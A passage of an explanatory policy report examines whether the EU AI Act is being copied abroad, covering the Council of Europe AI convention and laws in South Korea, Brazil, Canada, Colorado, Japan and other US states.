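According to Stoyanova, the text changed after its first draft of June 2022, which applied to both public authorities and private companies. That draft gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. It also set out levels of risk, with full or partial bans where the risk was unacceptable.

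In November 2022 the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate a human-rights treaty on its behalf. According to Almada and Radu, the draft instructions required the Commission to seek a risk-based approach fully compatible with the AI Act, with an important role for technical standards and certification. They feared that the EU would use the treaty as another way to spread the Act's model, and that Europe would then lose a chance to make up for the Act's gaps through international law.

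They wrote before the Council of Europe finished negotiating its AI treaty. By January 2023 the drafters had removed the levels of risk, and by July 2023 they had also removed the specific individual rights and the direct rules for private companies. The text adopted in May 2024 gives states general duties to protect human dignity, equality, privacy and other principles. States must also address the risks from private companies, but they have wide discretion over how.

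The convention is weaker than its first draft, but it is not much like the AI Act. Its drafters removed two features that the Act has, levels of risk and direct regulation of companies. Parona also finds the Act's reliance on private standards bodies and self-assessment "alien" to the convention. Stoyanova adds that leaving out levels of risk does not necessarily weaken the convention's duties, since it avoids the ambiguous exceptions that exclude some systems from the Act's high-risk rules.

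There is also no good evidence that the EU caused the cuts. The negotiating positions are confidential, and civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States for diluting the safeguards. Parona quotes another scholar, Nardocci, who thinks the Council of Europe influenced the EU more than the EU influenced it, because the EU added many references to human rights to the draft AI Act between 2021 and 2023.

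How the EU is implementing the convention seems to lend more support to Almada and Radu's fear. When the EU signed in September 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), itself based on Article 114, then provided that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

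De Conca considers the AI Act the wrong law for protecting fundamental rights, because product-safety law should deal only with hazards that technical and procedural measures can address. The Act does not have to protect those rights alone, since the "other relevant EU law" includes the GDPR and the equality directives. But the Council's decision that only the EU, and not its member states, is to join the convention narrows one route to stronger protection. Parona had imagined a national authority in an EU country using the convention to ban a system that the AI Act allows, which might eventually push the EU to raise its own standard.

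That choice also makes it harder for the convention to take effect, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. If the EU's 27 members stay out, the three ratifications from member states will have to come from the other 19.

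If the convention enters into force, the EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. With 27 votes, the EU could outvote the 20 other signatories on any question decided by simple majority, even if all of them ratified. Later interpretation could therefore bring the convention closer to the AI Act, although its drafters did not copy the Act's model.

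## Are other countries copying the Act?

Several governments have adopted or proposed laws that resemble the AI Act, mostly in sorting AI systems by risk. These laws usually leave out much of the Act's paperwork and its largest fines. Skeptics expected limited copying, some because they think the Act is too hard to copy and others because they think it is a poor model.

### Why the Act might make a bad template

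Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, thinks the Act is too confusing for other countries to adopt. It combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes, and he calls the result a "patchwork effect", a term quoted in Anda Bologa's 2025 survey for CEPA. Foreign officials would have to work out how the pieces fit together before they could adapt them.

Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, traces much of the trouble to late changes in the Act and calls the result a "legal monster". The Commission's 2021 draft had one definition of AI and a set of risk levels that depended on how people use a system. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added definitions of general-purpose AI models, general-purpose AI systems, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. A company now has to work out both its product's risk level and which of these definitions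 cover it.

He also expects new technology to make the Act outdated and force the EU to keep amending it. That happened to a 2000 directive on electronic money, which PayPal and similar services soon made obsolete and the EU replaced in 2009. The EU has already revised the AI Act, before most of the high-risk rules applied, but more because of late standards and compliance costs than because of new technology.

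Pagallo's criticism is a stronger argument against copying the whole Act than against borrowing parts of it. A legislature can adopt the list of high-risk uses without the rest. The GDPR was also complex, and many countries copied it.

Crum also doubts that other countries will adopt the Act as a whole, because so much of it is procedural. He finds few concrete rules apart from the prohibitions, a registration system and some transparency duties. Providers decide how to manage risks, document their choices and mostly certify their own compliance.

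The Act also combines two regulatory strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one strategy may come to dominate. Good rules for the underlying models could remove many of the risks in later applications, or controls on applications could determine how developers build the models. A country that copied the Act now would adopt both strategies before anyone knew which worked better.

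Crum prefers experimentalist governance, a theory from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes jurisdictions that face the same problem, are unsure how to solve it and have no central authority to decide for them. Each tries its own rules, watches how the others' rules work and copies whatever seems to suit it. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. In this account the EU is one of several regulators that both borrow and supply ideas.

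The theory fits selective borrowing well, but it would also fit almost any pattern of partial copying. Its distinctive claim is that regulators learn from results, and the Act's high-risk rules have not produced any yet. Drawing on research on how policies spread, Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish "learning", which means adopting a policy after it has worked elsewhere, from "imitation", which means adopting it before anyone can tell whether it works. The high-risk rules for hiring software don't start until December 2027, so any country that copies them before then is imitating.

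### Friction, resistance and disagreement

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada separates friction from active resistance. Friction can occur without any opposition to the EU, such as when a government wants rules like the Act's but lacks the legal and technical experts to administer them. Active resistance is deliberate and may come from companies that lobby against rules they find too burdensome, or from legislators who want a home-grown law, or one closer to an ally's, in the name of digital sovereignty.

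A country that lacks experts might also adopt the EU's approach to benefit from work that EU regulators have already done, as Almada (2025) notes in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*. It might then be unable to enforce what it had copied. Peru may end up in this position. CEPA counted two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's, plus 17 bills, and reported warnings that oversight there is too weak to make them effective.

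Other critics think countries should not copy the Act even if they can. In *Risks, innovation, and adaptability* (2024), the legal scholar Asress Gikay argues that the Act regulates both too much and too little, though Crum presents Gikay as a critic of over-regulation. The Act puts uses of AI into fixed categories in advance, but Gikay thinks regulators should judge risk in context, including how often the feared harm occurs.

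Gikay attributes the Act's fixed categories largely to the EU's wish to stay consistent with its existing product laws, a reason most other countries don't have. He wants the UK to keep relying on its current sector regulators, with a general principle for deciding what counts as high-risk.

Mantelero (2025) is more favorable. He suggests the Act could be a model for countries that adopt AI, because it combines free market access with respect for key values.

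### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's rules to spread into foreign law, and described four ways this could happen:

- **Blueprint.** A government copies EU rules because it has similar concerns and expects the rules to be good. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this channel would matter most, since the EU was early and was promoting its approach abroad.
- **Multilateral bodies.** The EU gets its ideas into international agreements and technical standards, which countries then adopt. Growing American and Chinese interest in AI standards could reduce its influence there.
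- **De facto pressure.** Exporters lobby for EU rules at home, as Bradford described. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case, an EU environmental management scheme that led to the international standard ISO 14001 in 1996.
- **Trade conditions.** The EU gives easier market access to countries whose rules match its own.

Trade incentives greatly helped the GDPR spread to other countries. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and received an "adequacy decision", which made it easier to transfer personal data there from the EU. Countries that copy the AI Act get no comparable benefit. A Japanese company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to meet the Act's requirements whatever Japanese law says, so Japan would gain little market access by copying the Act. This is probably the best reason to expect fewer countries to copy the AI Act than copied the GDPR.

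### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Its vocabulary is close to the EU's, with transparency requirements and a category of "high-impact" systems much like the EU's high-risk ones. Almada also sees a deeper similarity, in that both laws sort AI applications by risk and then apply established methods of risk regulation.

The Korean duties are much lighter than the EU's. In CEPA's account, the developer of a high-impact system files a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT and can choose whether to seek outside certification. The developer doesn't need a third-party audit or a long technical file before launch, and officials mostly step in afterward. The law has no equivalent of the EU's outright bans, and it provides tax breaks and research funds for Korean AI companies.

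The difference over audits is smaller than it sounds, because most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will also assess themselves. The difference in fines is enormous. Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about €21,000. In the EU, the maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover, but that applies to prohibited practices, which the Korean law does not have. A fairer comparison is with the EU's limit for most other violations, which for large companies is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

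*3% × €10 billion = €300 million, or roughly 14,000 times the Korean maximum*

A €21,000 fine is too small to make a large company redesign a product, but Korean officials can also order the company to fix a system, which may worry it more.

### Brazil, Canada, Colorado and Japan

| Law or bill | What it shares with the EU Act | What it leaves out or changes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | Bans on uses with excessive risk; duties for high-risk systems | Stronger individual rights; fines of at most 50 million reais per violation | Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house |
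| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Duties for "high-impact" systems; fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences | No EU-style list of banned uses; left "high-impact" for later regulations to define | Introduced in 2022; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | Duties for developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems in hiring, lending and similar fields | Concentrates on discrimination; no list of banned uses; no conformity assessment | Adopted in May 2024; in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 |
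| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Little beyond some of the same concerns | No risk tiers, bans or fines | Adopted in May 2025 |

Brazil's bill is the closest to the Act in structure. It would also add the individual rights that Almada and Radu found missing from the Act, so Brazilian legislators seem to have tried to improve on the EU's text. But CEPA reported that industry pushback, the kind of resistance Almada describes, had already weakened some of the bill's high-risk provisions.

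In its survey, CEPA named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's model, but Canada's bill has since lapsed because the parliamentary session ended. CEPA also described Japan as relying on voluntary frameworks. Japan now has a law, but it carries no fines, so it does not bring Japan much closer to the EU.

Norway is writing the AI Act into its own law, but this shouldn't count as copying because Norway takes on the EU's single-market rules under the European Economic Area treaty. Switzerland is more informative because it is outside that treaty and trades heavily with the EU. It rejected the Act's approach in favor of targeted changes to existing laws, while trying to stay compatible enough with EU rules to avoid penalizing Swiss companies.

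The survey found that the UK, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore were also taking lighter approaches. But Chile has a bill with EU-style risk tiers, so Greenleaf uses it as his example of emulation.

### The American frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models. These laws somewhat resemble the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Like the EU's Act, it identifies the models it covers by how much computation was used to train them, but its threshold is ten times as high (10^26 operations, against the EU's 10^25).

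New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws probably draw more on American sources than on the EU Act. The 10^26 threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and California's law followed a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California's law also lacks the copyright duty that the EU places on providers of general-purpose models. The EU may have had some influence, since legislators and companies on both sides of the Atlantic were discussing the same safety practices at the same time.

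### Pressure from Washington

Almada's article cites a February 2025 memorandum in which President Trump objected to "unfair" foreign fines and penalties on American companies. Crum writes that the US government now identifies closely with the interests of its technology companies. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the UK declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and every EU member state supported.

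American critics object to the Act's cost as well as its content. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act falls hardest on American companies because they supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. She also objects that the EU bases its maximum fines on a company's total turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a maximum fine of 7 percent would be $19.7 billion, more than the about $13 billion a year its AI business was bringing in.

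Another ITIF publication, *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), objects that EU rules spread without democratic participation by the people they affect. This objection is reasonable when companies apply EU rules abroad, but much weaker when an elected legislature, such as Brazil's, decides to borrow them.

The federal government has also opposed AI laws in American states. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU-like rules might reach the United States through state laws, which companies would then want the federal government to extend to the whole country. Colorado passed such a law. But in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in it he criticized Colorado's by name.

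Pressure from the Trump administration cannot explain everything that other countries left out. Korea's legislature passed its law, with its low fines, in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before his inauguration. The administration's threats are more likely to affect countries that are still deciding.

### Why similarity does not prove influence

A foreign law that resembles the AI Act counts as a de jure Brussels effect only if the EU helped to cause it, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out. Two legislatures worried about the same hiring software may adopt the same solution independently.

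Two similar laws may also have copied from the same source. Colorado's law and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both follow a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, so the close match is almost no evidence that Colorado copied the EU.

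Even so, the OECD's ideas are not wholly independent of the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report that the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which 42 countries signed, included many ideas from the EU's own expert group. A country could therefore pick up European ideas from the OECD without looking at the AI Act.

Risk tiers have a similar problem. Governments were regulating by risk long before they regulated AI, and Almada, drawing on Kaminski's work, argues that different AI laws took the same concepts from that tradition. Almada sees a danger in this even without copying, because laws built on the same concepts could all fail in the same way when technology changes.

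The dates of two laws are only weak evidence of whether one copied the other. Colorado's governor signed its AI law four days before the Council gave the AI Act final approval, but the EU's draft had been public since 2021, so Colorado could still have drawn on it. In 2018, before that draft, California passed a law requiring some bots to disclose that they are bots, so a country that adopts a chatbot notice rule may be following California.

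Lawmakers' own statements and citations are better evidence of copying. When California, Massachusetts and Maine reformed their rules on chemicals, they cited EU legislation. New Zealand's AI Forum said it drew on the EU's ethics guidelines when it wrote its AI principles. Almada's article cites American lawyers who describe Colorado's AI law as influenced by the EU, but that is weaker evidence than a statement from the law's sponsors would be.

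The EU can also inspire a bill that borrows little from the Act. Before Brazil's Senate took up its current bill, the lower house passed a different one. The bill's rapporteur called the EU's efforts the main inspiration, yet it left AI to the existing regulators in each sector instead of creating a new one.
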